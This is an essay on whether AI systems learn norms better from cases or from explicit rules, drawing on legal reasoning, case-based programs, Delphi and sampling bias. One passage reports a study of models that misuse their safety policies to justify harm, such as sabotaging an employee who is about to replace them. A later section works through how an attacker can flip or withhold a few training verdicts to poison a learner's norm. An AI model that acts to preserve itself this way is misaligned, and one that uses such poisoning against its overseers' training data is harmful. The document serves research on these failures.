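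Scott Brewer argued in 1996 that a court can't extend the innkeeper's liability to the steamboat operator without a rule that covers both, such as "anyone who lets a private room for the night must make good a theft from it". He thinks the judge guesses at a rule from the earlier cases, tests it against other cases and the reasons for having it, and then applies it by deduction. Larry Alexander thinks that a judge who finds two cases alike is either applying a rule or following a hunch, and that the comparison itself doesn't justify the decision.

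Cass Sunstein concedes that an analogy needs a principle, but he does not accept that the judge must have it beforehand. Judges can find a modest principle by comparing the cases, and they can agree on it while disagreeing about deeper theory. Lloyd Weinreb concedes less. He argues that people constantly use experience to match new situations to old ones, and that lawyers do the same with legal experience, so a rule that covers both the inn and the steamboat depends on the comparison between them, not the reverse. *Analogy, Expertise, and Experience* recounts that Justice Benjamin Cardozo also thought trained lawyers could see when two cases were "the same".

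Both sides have appealed to AI. *Aarm Wrestling*, which compares analogical and rule-based models of legal reasoning, discusses a 2003 article in which Dan Hunter attacks Brewer's use of AI. Brewer had written that AI research assumes a rule-based model can represent analogy. Hunter took him to mean that programs perform analogy entirely by rules, and replied that they do not. Both could be right, because someone could write a rule that reproduces SME's choice of the trolley over the thrown guest as a match for the patio, even though SME itself contains no rule about killing.

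Goodman's objection shows that a learner needs some way to favour certain similarities, but this need not be a rule about verdicts. SME favours relations that belong to a connected system, whatever the subject. Verdicts can also help. Blass and Forbus used the courts' conclusions to decide which trespass cases to merge, without giving the program the law of trespass.

The objection is stronger against the vocabulary used to describe the cases, since SME's matches depend on it. To compare the steamboat with an inn, for example, someone has to notice that renting a cabin is a way of lodging somewhere. Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2019), in *Reasoning with Legal Cases*, concluded that programs can't draw such analogies in novel situations without a comprehensive store of common sense, and that this was likely to remain infeasible. Language models have made that forecast look too pessimistic, because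 they encode a good deal of information about inns and boats. But YARN's mistakes show that a model can have information about things and still describe them at the wrong level.

### Cases that bind and cases that don't

Programs for legal argument avoid part of this dispute because people choose the vocabulary, and past cases determine how to weigh its terms against one another.

Kevin Ashley's HYPO, from the late 1980s, and the programs that followed it describe a case by its factors, which are recurring patterns of fact that favour one side. In one of Ashley's examples, a bar owner called Mason accuses the Jack Daniel distillery of taking his cocktail recipe. The *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (2021) uses the same two precedents as that example.

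| Factor | Favours | Mason | Yokana | American Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Others could work out the secret from the product | Defendant | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The owner disclosed it while negotiating with the defendant | Defendant | Yes | – | – |
| The owner disclosed it to outsiders | Defendant | – | Yes | – |
| The defendant knew it was confidential | Owner | Yes | – | Yes |
| The owner took security measures | Owner | Yes | – | – |
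| Nobody else made the product | Owner | Yes | – | – |
| A former employee brought materials to the defendant | Owner | – | Yes | Yes |
| **Winner** | | Undecided | Defendant | Owner |

HYPO builds an argument in three steps and leaves the decision to a person. It first cites Yokana for the distillery, because in both cases others could have worked out the secret. It then answers for Mason by distinguishing Yokana, or pointing out differences that weaken the comparison. Mason had taken security measures and, unlike the owner in Yokana, had not told outsiders the secret. HYPO also cites a counterexample, American Precision, which shares two factors with Mason's case and which the owner won. Finally, it replies for the distillery that Mason disclosed his recipe in negotiations and that no former employee took it.

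Later programs combined such arguments with rules. *Towards Supporting Legal Argumentation with NLP* (2024) describes one, CABARET, which used cases to interpret ill-defined terms in rules. Every explicit norm contains such terms. A ban on smoking in a house doesn't settle whether a caravan is a house or whether an electronic cigarette counts as smoking, and defining the terms only adds more words to interpret.

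Bruce McLaren's SIROCCO applied a similar idea to engineering ethics. The US National Society of Professional Engineers has a code that requires engineers to put public safety first and to keep clients' information confidential. In one case before its review board, an engineer was inspecting an apartment building's structure when the owner told him in confidence about electrical and mechanical faults that endangered the tenants. The board held that he should have told the authorities. SIROCCO stores such decisions with the provisions the board applied and the facts that made them relevant. Given a new case, it suggests provisions and precedents to consider. McLaren thought past decisions give an abstract principle much of its meaning, and he too left the verdict to people.

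John Horty's reason model of precedent defines more exactly how a past decision limits later ones. *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) describes each precedent in the model as having three parts: the factors present (s), the outcome (x), and the reason for it (X), which consists of one or more factors in s that favour x. The decision ranks X above all the opposing factors in s taken together, and later decisions must not contradict that ranking. A new case must therefore have outcome x if it contains all of X and no opposing factors beyond those in s.

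Suppose an AI agent has one past decision about medical records. A relative asked for a patient's record. The patient had asked for privacy, and her condition carried a stigma, but the agent's supervisor decided to share the record because the patient was in danger.

| Case | Factors for sharing | Factors for withholding | What the precedent requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past decision | Danger (the reason); a relative asks | Wish for privacy; stigma | – |
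| A doctor asks | Danger | Wish for privacy | Share |
| A violent former partner asks | Danger | Wish for privacy; the person asking has threatened the patient | Either |

The old decision is binding when the doctor asks. Withholding the record would put the patient's wish for privacy above the danger to her, and the supervisor has already decided that the danger matters more. The absence of a relative makes no difference because the decision didn't depend on one being involved.

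When the former partner asks for the record, the supervisor can treat the request differently from the one in the old decision, but she can't justify that by citing privacy alone. Her reason for withholding the record has to include the threat. If she withholds it for that reason, the working rule gains an exception that nobody had to foresee, and becomes "share the record of a patient in danger unless the person asking has threatened the patient".

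Without the supervisor's reason, the agent would learn less from the past decision. Horty's result model treats all the factors on the winning side as the reason, so the agent could conclude only that danger and a relative's request together outweigh privacy and stigma. It would then be free to refuse the doctor. Here, stating the reason makes one case apply to more situations, much as explaining the rule against smoking does.

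Horty has also shown that courts that keep these rankings consistent may reach exactly the same decisions as courts that treat each precedent as a rule they can narrow but not ignore. In his model, therefore, a record of reasoned cases places the same limits on later decisions as a set of rules with exceptions.

The model's result depends on someone choosing the factors and fixing which side each one favours, which Dancy says nobody can do in general. It also depends on treating every past decision as correct. A learner that uses Bayes' rule can outweigh a wrong verdict with later ones, but in the reason model a single careless decision creates a ranking that binds until someone overrules it. Precedents may also contradict each other, a problem *When Precedents Clash* (2024) addresses.

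In 2022, Ilaria Canavotto and Horty proposed that machines could acquire norms from people's decisions in particular cases, made as the cases arise, with each decision constraining the next. This would suit someone like Karli, who could not list her exceptions in advance. WWTF, a Viennese research fund, describes a related project led by Horty, the logician Agata Ciabattoni and the AI researcher Mateis. They hope to derive complex norms from simple decisions and to translate existing norms, such as traffic regulations, into a form that AI systems can use.

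Developers can also start with the rules and produce cases from them. *SpecAlign* (2026) generates training preferences from a provider's written specification, including preferences for cases near the boundaries of its rules. It reports that several models complied better with the specification after this training, without becoming excessively cautious.

### Turning patterns into rules

Blass and Forbus' 2023 legal study allows a rough test of whether a merged pattern works as well as a rule, because its program used the same patterns both directly and as rules. To turn a pattern into a rule, the program kept the facts that appeared in more than 60% of the merged cases and replaced the people and things in them with variables. The court's conclusion became the "then" part of the rule, and the other facts became the "if" part.

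Blass and Forbus had a good reason to compare several cases instead of copying the rule from one judgment. A judge may declare that facts A, B and C together lead to a certain outcome, and a later judge, in a case without C, may decide that A and B are enough. Comparing the two decisions can show that the rule no longer requires C.

The table gives the number of cases each method solved with its first answer.

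| Method | Someone liable (71 cases) | Nobody liable (29 cases) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analogy with patterns and single cases | 14 | 3 | 17 |
| Analogy with patterns only, no missing facts allowed | 2 | 26 | 28 |
| Analogy with patterns only, two missing facts allowed | 11 | 21 | 32 |
| Rules made from the patterns | 23 | 24 | 47 |
| LegalBERT, choosing among four answers | 23 | 10 | 33 |

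The methods in the second and third rows use only patterns from cases in which someone was liable. Each method limits how many of a pattern's facts can be missing from the new case. If more are missing, the program concludes that nobody is liable. When no facts could be missing, the program got nearly all the liability cases wrong, evidently because the patterns still contained irrelevant facts and it treated their absence as a gap in the claim.

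The rules came from the same patterns and contained the same irrelevant facts, yet they solved many more of those cases. Blass and Forbus suggest this is because the program tried every rule, whereas the analogical methods could use only one pattern at a time and might start with the wrong one. The rules also had an easier test, since the program only checked whether they led to the conclusion at issue in the case, while the analogical methods had to produce that conclusion themselves. A rule that also wrongly condemned a bystander would not have lowered the score.

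In another comparison, rules did worse than analogy, which used patterns and single cases to solve 38 of the 71 liability cases, with up to six tries and the court's answer to check against. A program that kept only the rules would also lose the single cases, which produced most of analogy's successes on the first try. Blass and Forbus conclude that the best method depends on the task, because analogy tolerates imperfect matches, a drawback when people need logical correctness.

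### Five rules, with and without reasons

Developers of language models disagree about how much to rely on rules. Li and colleagues see part of this disagreement in the difference between OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. If a model understands why a rule exists, it may work out what to do where no rule applies. But values may be too vague to constrain a model in unfamiliar situations, and if so, more detailed rules would help more.

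The researchers tested this with three specifications built on the same five rules. The first gave only the rules and the behaviour they required. The second added the values and motives behind each rule. The third instead split each rule into many subrules to match the second in length. They then midtrained, fine-tuned and tested the two Qwen models much as in their experiment on agents facing replacement, using the same amount of text for each specification.

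Both additions reduced harmful actions overall. The researchers also looked for policy misuse, their term for a model reinterpreting its own safety policies to justify harm. For example, a model might read a rule about protecting company data as permission to sabotage the employee who is about to replace it.

| Specification | Policy misuse, Qwen2.5-32B | Policy misuse, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Five rules only | 20% | 6% |
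| Five rules with many subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Five rules with reasons | 2% | 0% |

Reasons reduced misuse more than subrules did. The difference was clear on the older model but only two points on the newer one, where little misuse remained to remove. This makes sense, because a model given the reason for a rule has less room to use the rule against its purpose, while each subrule closes only one loophole. Adding subrules also helped, and it is a little like adding cases, since each subrule decides a narrow class of them.

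Every specification contained the five rules, however, and every model trained on example conversations. To find out whether cases can replace rules, Li and colleagues would have needed to train a model on the cases, and perhaps the reasons, without the rules. In a comment on the LessWrong version of their post, one of the researchers says that the models in these safety tests had already been through ordinary instruction training. They had therefore learned many norms before they saw the five rules. The experiment shows that rules alone are a poor way to teach, at least for this kind of misconduct, but not that a developer can leave them out.

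### Learning a norm and enforcing it

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing what a learner needs with what people need. A learner may not need an explicit rule to acquire a norm, but people may still need one to check what it has learned, contest its decisions or hold it to a standard.

The evidence on learning partly supports the view that explicit rules are unnecessary. Children pick up norms that nobody has stated to them, and language models can improve through rewards that come without explanation. But in both cases, something besides the verdicts on examples helps the learner choose between rival patterns. It may be a general preference for connected relations, a vocabulary that somebody chose, or earlier training on text full of stated rules and reasons.

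A model may learn a norm from examples without an explicit rule, but a tester has to know what would count as a mistake. To build a case that separates the intended norm from a similar rule that fits the same examples, the tester must be able to say how the two differ, which comes close to stating the norm. The tester could instead compare the model's verdicts on new cases with those of a panel. This would reveal errors, but without a general description of the norm, nobody could tell how far they extend.

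People can contest a decision by comparing past cases, without explicit rules. Bench-Capon and Atkinson (2022) note in *Using Argumentation Schemes to Model Legal Reasoning* that a classifier's training examples can act like precedents in a settled area of law. They mention work that uses this kind of reasoning to explain classifiers' outputs in tasks including university admissions. A rejected applicant could then ask which earlier applicant the system treated as the closest match, and argue that her case differs. This works only if the system relied on the precedent it cites, which is hard to establish for a large neural network.

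Rules have a clearer advantage in law when people need to know their legal position. *Context Graphs for Legal Reasoning and Argumentation* (2020) notes that rule-based models can systematically handle who must prove what, and to what standard. It also reports an argument that analogy accounts better for judges' discretion and how they find reasons to distinguish a case.

An explicit norm also covers many acts at once, and *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2024) gives rules for working out which ones. A prohibition extends to more specific acts, so if your sister forbids you to help her cook, she also forbids you to help her cook vegetables. An obligation extends to more general acts but not to more specific ones. A duty to wear a helmet on a bicycle implies a duty to wear head protection, but a duty to cook on Monday doesn't imply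 a duty to cook vegetables. If your sister later asks you to help with the vegetables, the calculus makes an exception for vegetables and keeps the ban on helping with other dishes. Similarity alone can't supply these inferences, because cooking vegetables is just as similar to cooking whether she has forbidden it or required it.

People can check a model against rules kept outside it. A developer could train a model on cases and reasons, then test its conduct against written rules it has never read. The developer could also add fixed rules that block certain actions or, as in Olson and Forbus's work on moral axioms, prevent the model from learning certain lessons. When a rule and the model disagree, though, the rule may be wrong. For example, an agent that told an ambulance crew about Karli's penicillin allergy would violate her original ban on sharing her medical records. She would probably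 want to change the ban, but she would need a case like this to see why.

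## What unrepresentative cases teach

Karli's ban on sharing her medical records could work well for years before an ambulance crew asked about her penicillin allergy. Disambiguating cases like that one may be rare. If they make up 1% of the situations a system will meet, and its trainers pick 100 situations at random, the chance that the sample contains no such case is 0.99^100, or about 37%.

One such case may not be enough either. The idealised learner that started with odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of the surface rule needed three of them.

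| Random cases | Chance of no disambiguating case | Chance of at least three |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 8% |
| 300 | 5% | 58% |
| 630 | 0.2% | 95% |

These figures assume a fair sample. If disambiguating cases appear in the sample at only a tenth of their natural rate, a sample of 630 will still include none about 53% of the time. If the sampling method excludes them entirely, a larger sample doesn't help. Claude 4's chat-based safety training came close to excluding them entirely.

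### When a gap looks like evidence

A learner may also draw conclusions from the examples that are missing. In 2001 the psychologists Joshua Tenenbaum and Thomas Griffiths described the size principle, by which examples drawn at random from a category favour the smallest category that contains them all.

Suppose a norm against false alarms covers either 4 kinds of act, all spoken, or 12 kinds, which also include emails, sirens and faked sensor readings. A learner sees three violations, and all are spoken. If someone drew them at random from the norm's own scope, each particular kind of act had a 1 in 4 chance of coming up under the narrow norm and a 1 in 12 chance under the broad one. The odds therefore shift towards the narrow norm by

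(1/4)^3 ÷ (1/12)^3 = 3^3 = 27

Both norms condemn all three acts, but if the norm also covered emails and sirens, it would be something of a coincidence that all three examples were spoken.

The calculation changes if someone chose the three acts without considering the norm and only then asked for verdicts. Both norms predict the same verdicts, so the ratio is 1 and the examples favour neither norm.

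A learner goes wrong if it assumes its examples were drawn at random from all the cases the norm covers when they came from somewhere else. Suppose the norm is broad, but the trainers took their examples from the records of a village where people raise alarms only by shouting. After three examples the learner favours the narrow norm by 27 to 1, and after ten by 59,049 to 1. Extra cases on which two rules agreed were useless to the earlier learner, but here they make the learner more confident of the wrong norm. If it knew how the trainers had found the examples, it would conclude nothing from the absence of emails.

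Whether an AI system makes this inference depends partly on its training. A classifier trained only to give a verdict on each case isn't rewarded for predicting which cases appear, so its objective doesn't directly favor the narrow norm. A language model trained to predict whole stories also learns which cases people describe, and could treat the missing cases as evidence.

### How people infer the scope of a rule

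People seem to reason about moral rules in a similar way. Many rules forbid causing an outcome but not allowing it, and some psychologists attribute this distinction to emotion or to an innate moral grammar. Nichols, Kumar and colleagues, in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (2016), proposed that children could instead learn it from little evidence by using the size principle. The ways of causing an outcome are a subset of the ways of causing or allowing it, so if every violation a child hears about involves someone causing harm, the narrower rule, which forbids only causing it, is more likely to be correct.

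The blog post *Learning social rules* (2016) outlines some experiments in which people saw examples of somebody breaking a rule by doing something that caused an outcome. When they then judged new examples, they extended the rule to other actions with other outcomes of the same sort, but not to people who had merely failed to prevent an outcome.

In *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, Ayars and Nichols (2017) report that participants drew this line between acts and omissions after a single example. The size principle alone can hardly explain that. If the broader rule covers twice as many kinds of conduct, one example favours the narrower rule by only 2 to 1. People must already have leaned towards the narrower rule, perhaps from birth. Ayars and Nichols suggest that people learned this bias, because most of the rules they meet forbid acts and not omissions, and they come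 to expect the same of new rules. On this account, skewed examples of old norms affect how a learner fills the gaps in a new one.

The same reasoning can produce less attractive norms. Partington, Nichols and Kushnir studied parochial rules, which apply only within a particular group. They use experiments and computational analyses to show that learners who follow simple statistical principles will acquire a parochial rule when the evidence fits one, even without a deep tribal bias. A child who hears only about wrongs done by members of her own community might reasonably conclude that the rule applies only to those members.

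In each case the inference is sound only if the examples fairly represent what the rule covers. Parents probably scold a child for pushing a vase off a table more often than for watching it roll off. Scoldings for watching may be rare because parents seldom notice it, even if they would condemn it when they did.

A learner also needs a policy for acts that no rule mentions. Nichols's *Rational rules* explains statistically how people come to believe that whatever the rules do not forbid is permitted. That policy is reasonable when the list of prohibitions is fairly complete. But if a trainer never thought of an act, the learner will treat the missing rule as permission.

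### Stories from a crowd

Anyone who collects cases for a machine has to decide whom to ask. Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison of Georgia Tech asked internet users to write simple stories about everyday tasks, for a system called Quixote. Georgia Tech's *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents* (2016) describes how it works:

1. An earlier program, Scheherazade, collects many stories about the same task and works out a plot graph, a map of the events and the orders in which they can happen.
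2. Quixote turns this graph into a tree of all the acceptable sequences of events.
3. The tree supplies a reward for reinforcement learning. An agent practising by trial and error earns reward when it acts as the protagonists of the stories do.

In *Learning from Stories*, Harrison, Banerjee and Riedl wanted people who can't program to be able to train an agent just by telling stories. In their main example, a robot has to fetch a prescription drug as quickly as possible. Robbing the pharmacy would be fastest, but the people in the stories wait in line and pay, so the robot learns to do that. They tested the idea in a small simulated grid called Pharmacy World.

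In a comment copied into a forum thread about the research, Riedl says that Quixote has not learned the lesson "do not steal" and "simply prefers to not steal" after imitating the stories. The pharmacy stories support several rules, such as "don't take what isn't yours" and "in a pharmacy, stand in line". An agent that follows the second might stay in line when a customer ahead of it collapses.

More stories would help only if some included a disambiguating event, such as a medical emergency. Few people tell such stories, and Quixote might discard the ones they do tell. It filters noise out of the stories before it builds the tree, which is sensible when contributors wander off the subject. But if only one story in a hundred includes an emergency, that story may look much like a mistake. Riedl considered the method best suited to robots with a limited purpose, where this problem matters less.

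### A comic strip for children

Riedl, Harrison and others later used a source that already labels behavior as good or bad. In the American comic strip *Goofus & Gallant*, one boy always behaves badly and the other always behaves well. In *Learning Norms from Stories* (2019), Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues trained several models to classify descriptions from the strip as normative (in line with social norms) or non-normative.

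The strip is useful teaching material because it often puts the two boys in similar situations, so its panels come close to contrast pairs. But the boys' names are a surface feature that perfectly predicts which behavior is good, so a learner that could see them could classify every panel without considering the behavior.

*Reducing Non-Normative Text Generation from Language Models* (2020) reports that the classifier also performed well, with little or no extra training, on popular plot points and summaries of science fiction. This suggests that it did not depend on surface details such as bicycles and school lunches. A later project, *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior* (2021), used the classifier to steer agents in text-based games towards acceptable actions.

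Such tests show that a classifier can recognise familiar kinds of good and bad conduct in new settings. They are weaker evidence about norms that the strip omits or that have changed. The same paper notes that Gallant behaves like an exemplary child in Western society at the time of the comics. He has no employees or patients and cannot vote, so the strip omits the norms for those roles. If he always obeys adults, his behaviour fits both "obey adults" and "obey people with a right to give you orders", and a classifier could apply the simpler rule to a story about a corrupt official.

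*The Goofus & Gallant Story Corpus for Practical Value Alignment* (2025) adds the pictures and a second task, in which a model must identify the social principle that an action follows or violates. The extra label gives the model part of the reason for each verdict, but it doesn't widen the range of situations.

### Delphi's 1.7 million judgments

Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2021, learned from far more cases. It was a language model with 11 billion parameters that answered questions about whether an action was acceptable. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) describes its training set, the Commonsense Norm Bank, as 1.7 million judgments of everyday situations. The developers assembled these from existing datasets and kept the verdicts that crowdworkers (people paid online for small tasks) had given.

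Counting the datasets separately makes the evidence look more independent than it is. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), a critical response, points out that all the original datasets came partly or entirely from Reddit. A forum for judging quarrels, like the one van Nuenen and Sachdeva drew on, supplied all or much of three of them, and Moral Stories, one of those three, took its norms from another of the three. Gaps in one dataset could therefore recur in others.

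*The New York Times* reported in November 2021 that when the psychologist Joseph Austerweil asked Delphi whether it was right to kill one person to save 100 others, it answered yes. When he changed the number to 101, it answered no. No plausible norm supports both answers, so Delphi was evidently responding to something about the wording. Few people post on Reddit about killing one person to save a hundred, and a million judgments about everyday matters like roommates and weddings are little help in answering that question.

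Even when Delphi answers correctly, its answer may not show which moral theory its verdicts fit. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022), which tried to find the theory that fits them best, discusses a test in which Delphi judges killing four people to be worse than killing one. A utilitarian, who judges acts by their results, would agree, and so would a deontologist, who holds that some acts are wrong whatever the results. They disagree about whether killing one person to save four is acceptable, so a test needs to include that question to tell the two theories apart.

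*Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, a new account by Delphi's developers published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025, describes Delphi as a system that predicts the moral judgments of people in the United States. It lists limited cultural awareness and pervasive biases among Delphi's failings. The developers also favour a hybrid approach, in the spirit of the philosopher John Rawls, that combines judgments about cases with general principles. Naming the population is an improvement because it tells users whose judgments they are getting, but it doesn't make the cases more typical of that population's lives. People rarely ask strangers to judge a quarrel unless something about it is odd or painful.

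### The cases people tell

Judges face a similar difficulty when they make law by deciding disputes. Schauer's *Do Cases Make Bad Law?* (2006) argues that the dispute in front of a judge may mislead her about the many future cases her rule will govern, although lawyers often praise the method because a real dispute shows how a rule will work in practice. People overestimate how common an event is when it comes easily to mind, and they tend to judge later examples by the first one. The judge also has to reach a fair result for the parties, which may tempt her to adopt whatever rule produces it.

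Schauer's best-known example is *New York Times v. Sullivan*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1964. An Alabama official was using a libel suit to punish a newspaper over the civil rights movement, and the Court responded with a rule that makes it very hard for public officials to win such suits. Schauer notes that no other country had adopted the rule in the forty years since. He says the same judges would almost certainly have written a different rule without those facts before them, though he does not say the rule was wrong. In another example, the Court set standards for expert testimony in a case where an expert made a flimsy argument that a tyre had failed because of its design, though its owner had driven it bald.

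He admits that his examples may also be unrepresentative, and uses them only to show that the distortion can happen, not how often it does.

Another part of his argument applies directly to machines because it doesn't depend on human psychology. Disputes reach an appeal court mainly when both sides think they can win, so the court seldom sees the situations that a rule handles well. Suppose people apply a rule 10,000 times and it gives the right result 9,900 times. If all 100 failures become cases but only 1 in 100 successes does, the record will contain 100 failures and 99 successes. A learner that treated the record as a fair sample would estimate that the rule works about half the time.

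Stories and moral dilemmas are selected in a similar way. Fables leave out the days when the shepherd sees no wolf and raises no alarm, and the dilemmas about bombs and trolleys all put lives at stake. A system that learned only from such material might mistake routine situations for emergencies and make exceptions to ordinary rules too readily. The pharmacy stories have the opposite fault, since nothing goes wrong in most of them. A trainer who knew the rates could correct for them, for instance by counting each recorded success in the example above 100 times. But the rates are usually unknown, and weighting can't restore a kind of case that is entirely missing from the record.

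### Whether more precedents help

In *Judges as Rulemakers*, a reply published alongside Schauer's article, Sherwin accepts most of his argument but thinks the common law has a partial remedy. Judges have to search earlier decisions for rules and analogies, so they see facts beyond the dispute at hand. One or two cases in which an existing rule worked well may be enough to stop a judge from rewriting it for an unusual litigant.

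She defends the search for analogies more than the analogies themselves, because she agrees with Alexander that a comparison justifies nothing unless a rule supports it. Someone who sides with Weinreb will value analogy more highly, but can still agree with her that looking at more cases helps.

How much earlier cases help depends on where they come from. A judge who reads fifty earlier decisions sees fifty disputes that, like the new one, somebody thought worth fighting over. Reading them corrects for the peculiarities of a single litigant, but not for the ways litigated disputes differ from those that never reach court.

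Rachlinski, in *Bottom-Up versus Top-Down Lawmaking*, adds evidence that sympathy for one party can change which analogy people accept. In an experiment by Keith Holyoak and Dan Simon, participants had to decide whether a man was liable for a defamatory post on an internet bulletin board, which depended partly on whether such a board is like a newspaper. When participants read good things about the man's character, they became more inclined to find for him and changed their view of the bulletin board to fit that verdict. Someone who reads vivid details while labeling training cases could do the same, and the learner would then receive a distorted analogy along with the verdict.

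A study by Cass Sunstein and colleagues supports comparing cases. They asked people to set punitive damages for an outrageous fraud and for a physical injury that a company had recklessly caused. Awards were higher for the fraud when each person saw only one case, but higher for the injury when people saw both, apparently because the comparison reminded them that physical harm is worse. Trainers who collect verdicts one case at a time may therefore get a ranking that the same people would reject if they saw the cases together.

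Rachlinski concludes that neither courts nor legislatures are better lawmakers in general. Legislators see the wider pattern but often fail to foresee how their words will apply. For example, prosecutors and private parties used an American law aimed at the Mafia in ways that Congress had not imagined. Rules written in advance can also start from an unrepresentative case. Schauer and Zeckhauser observe in *The Trouble with Cases* that lawmakers increasingly write such rules after notorious events. A developer who adds a line to a model specification after each embarrassing headline also risks basing rules on unrepresentative cases.

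### Sampling widely, asking and abstaining

The obvious remedy is to collect cases from more people and more kinds of situations. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, to reproduce the spread of answers in American opinion surveys instead of one correct answer. On a question about increased spending on education, for example, 53.8% of people called it a top priority and 34% called it important but not a top priority. A model that learned only the majority view would not reflect the second group's view.

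On questions the model had not seen, training reduced the average distance between its answers and the public's from 0.22 to 0.13, where 0 is a perfect match, but those questions came from the same surveys as the training questions. Improvement on other topics depended on how closely they were related to the training topics, and models sometimes changed in unexpected ways, such as becoming less creative. This small study measured opinions rather than norms, but it suggests that a sample has to cover the relevant topics as well as contain enough questions. By contrast, OpenAI's health-only training improved conduct on most of the unrelated tests. Training on a narrow range of situations may do less harm when the reward targets traits that matter in all situations.

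Asking about uncertain cases makes better use of people's time. If disambiguating cases make up 1% of situations, trainers must label about 300 random ones to get three. A system that tracks both rules could look through the same 300 and ask only about the three on which the rules disagree. In Moya and colleagues' 2026 work on ties, selected examples taught a model more than random ones, which supports the general idea.

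A system has to detect its own uncertainty before it can ask about a case, and a network that has settled on the surface rule will apply it confidently to the cases it ought to ask about. Training several networks and checking where their outputs differ may help, but they may all make the same mistake if they rely on the same features. Training a model to ask can also go wrong, as when Google DeepMind's model began to ask all the time.

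When nobody is available to answer, a system could decline to decide. Schauer similarly recommends that judges settle a dispute on narrow grounds and wait for more cases before announcing a general rule. Current training may work against such restraint. In *AbstentionBench* (2025), Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 language models on questions that had no answer, lacked necessary details or rested on false assumptions. They found that training models to reason made them 24% worse at abstaining, on average. The questions were mostly factual and the models are now more than a year old, so the figure is weak evidence of how today's systems handle unfamiliar norms.

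Making a model abstain more often is useful only if it abstains in the right cases. OpenAI's training for beneficial traits made its model refuse more often, and refusals can also do harm. If Karli is unconscious when the ambulance crew asks about her allergy, her agent can't consult her, and declining to decide has the same effect as withholding the record.

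## What adversarially chosen cases teach

Someone who wanted Karli's medical records could try to teach her agent the wrong norm. He might repeatedly tell it, falsely, that sharing records with strangers is fine. Or he might give it only true verdicts, picking cases in which sharing a record was right, such as when the patient was unconscious, and leaving out every case in which it was wrong. A reviewer who checks verdicts one at a time can catch the false ones but would miss the biased selection, because each verdict in it is correct.

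### Three verdicts in a hundred

Consider again the idealised learner that starts at 1,000 to 1 in favour of a surface rule S over the intended norm R, and expects 5% of verdicts to be wrong. Suppose it has a hundred training cases, of which k = 5 are disambiguating. A true verdict on one of those five multiplies the odds for R by 19, and a flipped verdict divides them by 19. If an attacker flips m of the k verdicts, the exponent in the formula falls from k to k − 2m:

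odds of R over S = (1/L) × ((1 − e)/e)^(k − 2m)

| Flipped verdicts (m) | Exponent | Odds, R against S | Probability of R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 2,476 to 1 | 99.96% |
| 1 | 3 | 6.9 to 1 | 87.3% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 to 53 | 1.9% |
| 3 | −1 | 1 to 19,000 | 0.005% |

If three of the five disambiguating verdicts are flipped, the cases themselves favour S. Two flips are enough to put S ahead, because the learner's prior favours S enough to make up the difference. Random mistakes at the same rate would rarely matter. If three of the hundred verdicts flipped at random, the chance that all three were among those five would be about 1 in 16,000, and the chance that at least two were would be about 0.6%.

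Leaving out a disambiguating case lowers the exponent by 1, half as much as flipping it. An attacker who never lies can therefore put S ahead by removing three of the five cases. The attacker can do more damage to a learner that assumes its cases are a random sample. That learner will treat the missing cases as evidence for a narrower norm, like the learner that was shown only shouted false alarms.

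Making the learner distrust every verdict is a poor defence. If it expected one verdict in five to be wrong, it would need all five true verdicts to overcome its prior, so a single flip would make S more probable again. Adding more disambiguating cases works better. With 25 of them and the original error rate, the attacker would have to flip 12 verdicts.

### Weighing what people say

A learner could also trust some sources more than others. Olson and Forbus's systems, which learn norms from people's statements, do this with the Dempster–Shafer theory of evidence. The theory lets a learner leave part of its confidence unassigned instead of dividing all of it among the possible answers. *Normative Testimony and Belief Functions* argues that this suits norm learning because a hearer has no obvious prior probability for what a community believes, but can estimate how likely a speaker is to be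 sincere.

An act can be obligatory, optional or forbidden. For each report, the learner divides a total weight of 1 among sets of these answers. If a report that an act is forbidden has a weight of 0.9, the learner puts 0.9 on "forbidden" and the remaining 0.1 on the set of all three, which represents not knowing the answer. For a vaguer report, such as "you don't have to", the learner puts the 0.9 on the set "optional or forbidden".

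To combine two reports, the learner uses Dempster's rule:

1. It multiplies each weight in one report by each weight in the other.
2. It gives each product to whatever answers the two sets share.
3. It discards the products of sets that share nothing, since those reports contradict each other.
4. It scales up the remaining weights so that they add up to 1.

Suppose an honest speaker reports that kicking dogs is forbidden, and then two liars report that it is obligatory. All three reports have a weight of 0.9. When the learner combines the honest report with the first lie, 0.81 of the weight is contradictory and is discarded. That leaves 0.09 on "forbidden", 0.09 on "obligatory" and 0.01 on "no idea", and the learner divides each by 0.19 so that they sum to 1.

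| Reports so far | Forbidden | Obligatory | No idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| One honest report | 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 |
| And one lie | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.05 |
| And a second lie | 0.08 | 0.91 | 0.01 |

The learner's belief in an answer is the weight on that answer alone. The answer's plausibility is that weight plus the weight on any larger set that contains the answer, such as "no idea". The learner accepts an answer when the average of belief and plausibility reaches 0.9, a threshold the paper describes as arbitrary. Here it accepts "forbidden" after the honest report, nothing after the first lie, and "obligatory" after the second.

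When all reports have a weight of 0.9, the result depends almost entirely on how many more reports one side has than the other. With 100 honest reports and 101 lies, the learner's belief in "obligatory" would still be about 0.91, so the learner would accept it.

Giving examples unequal weights offers some protection against misleading ones. In the paper's island example, a visitor gives a weight of 0.9 to her friend Mary's remark that shoes aren't required. A barista then shouts at a customer to put on his shoes, but the barista's boss has just scolded him, so the visitor gives the order a weight of only 0.3. Her belief that shoes aren't required falls to 0.86, and she still accepts it.

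The paper proposes that hearers estimate a speaker's sincerity by asking how often they themselves would be truthful in the same situation. It acknowledges that an artificial agent would have no such experience to draw on. A liar could also exploit the method, because an honest hearer who imagines a relaxed private conversation will expect to tell the truth in it, and so will trust the liar.

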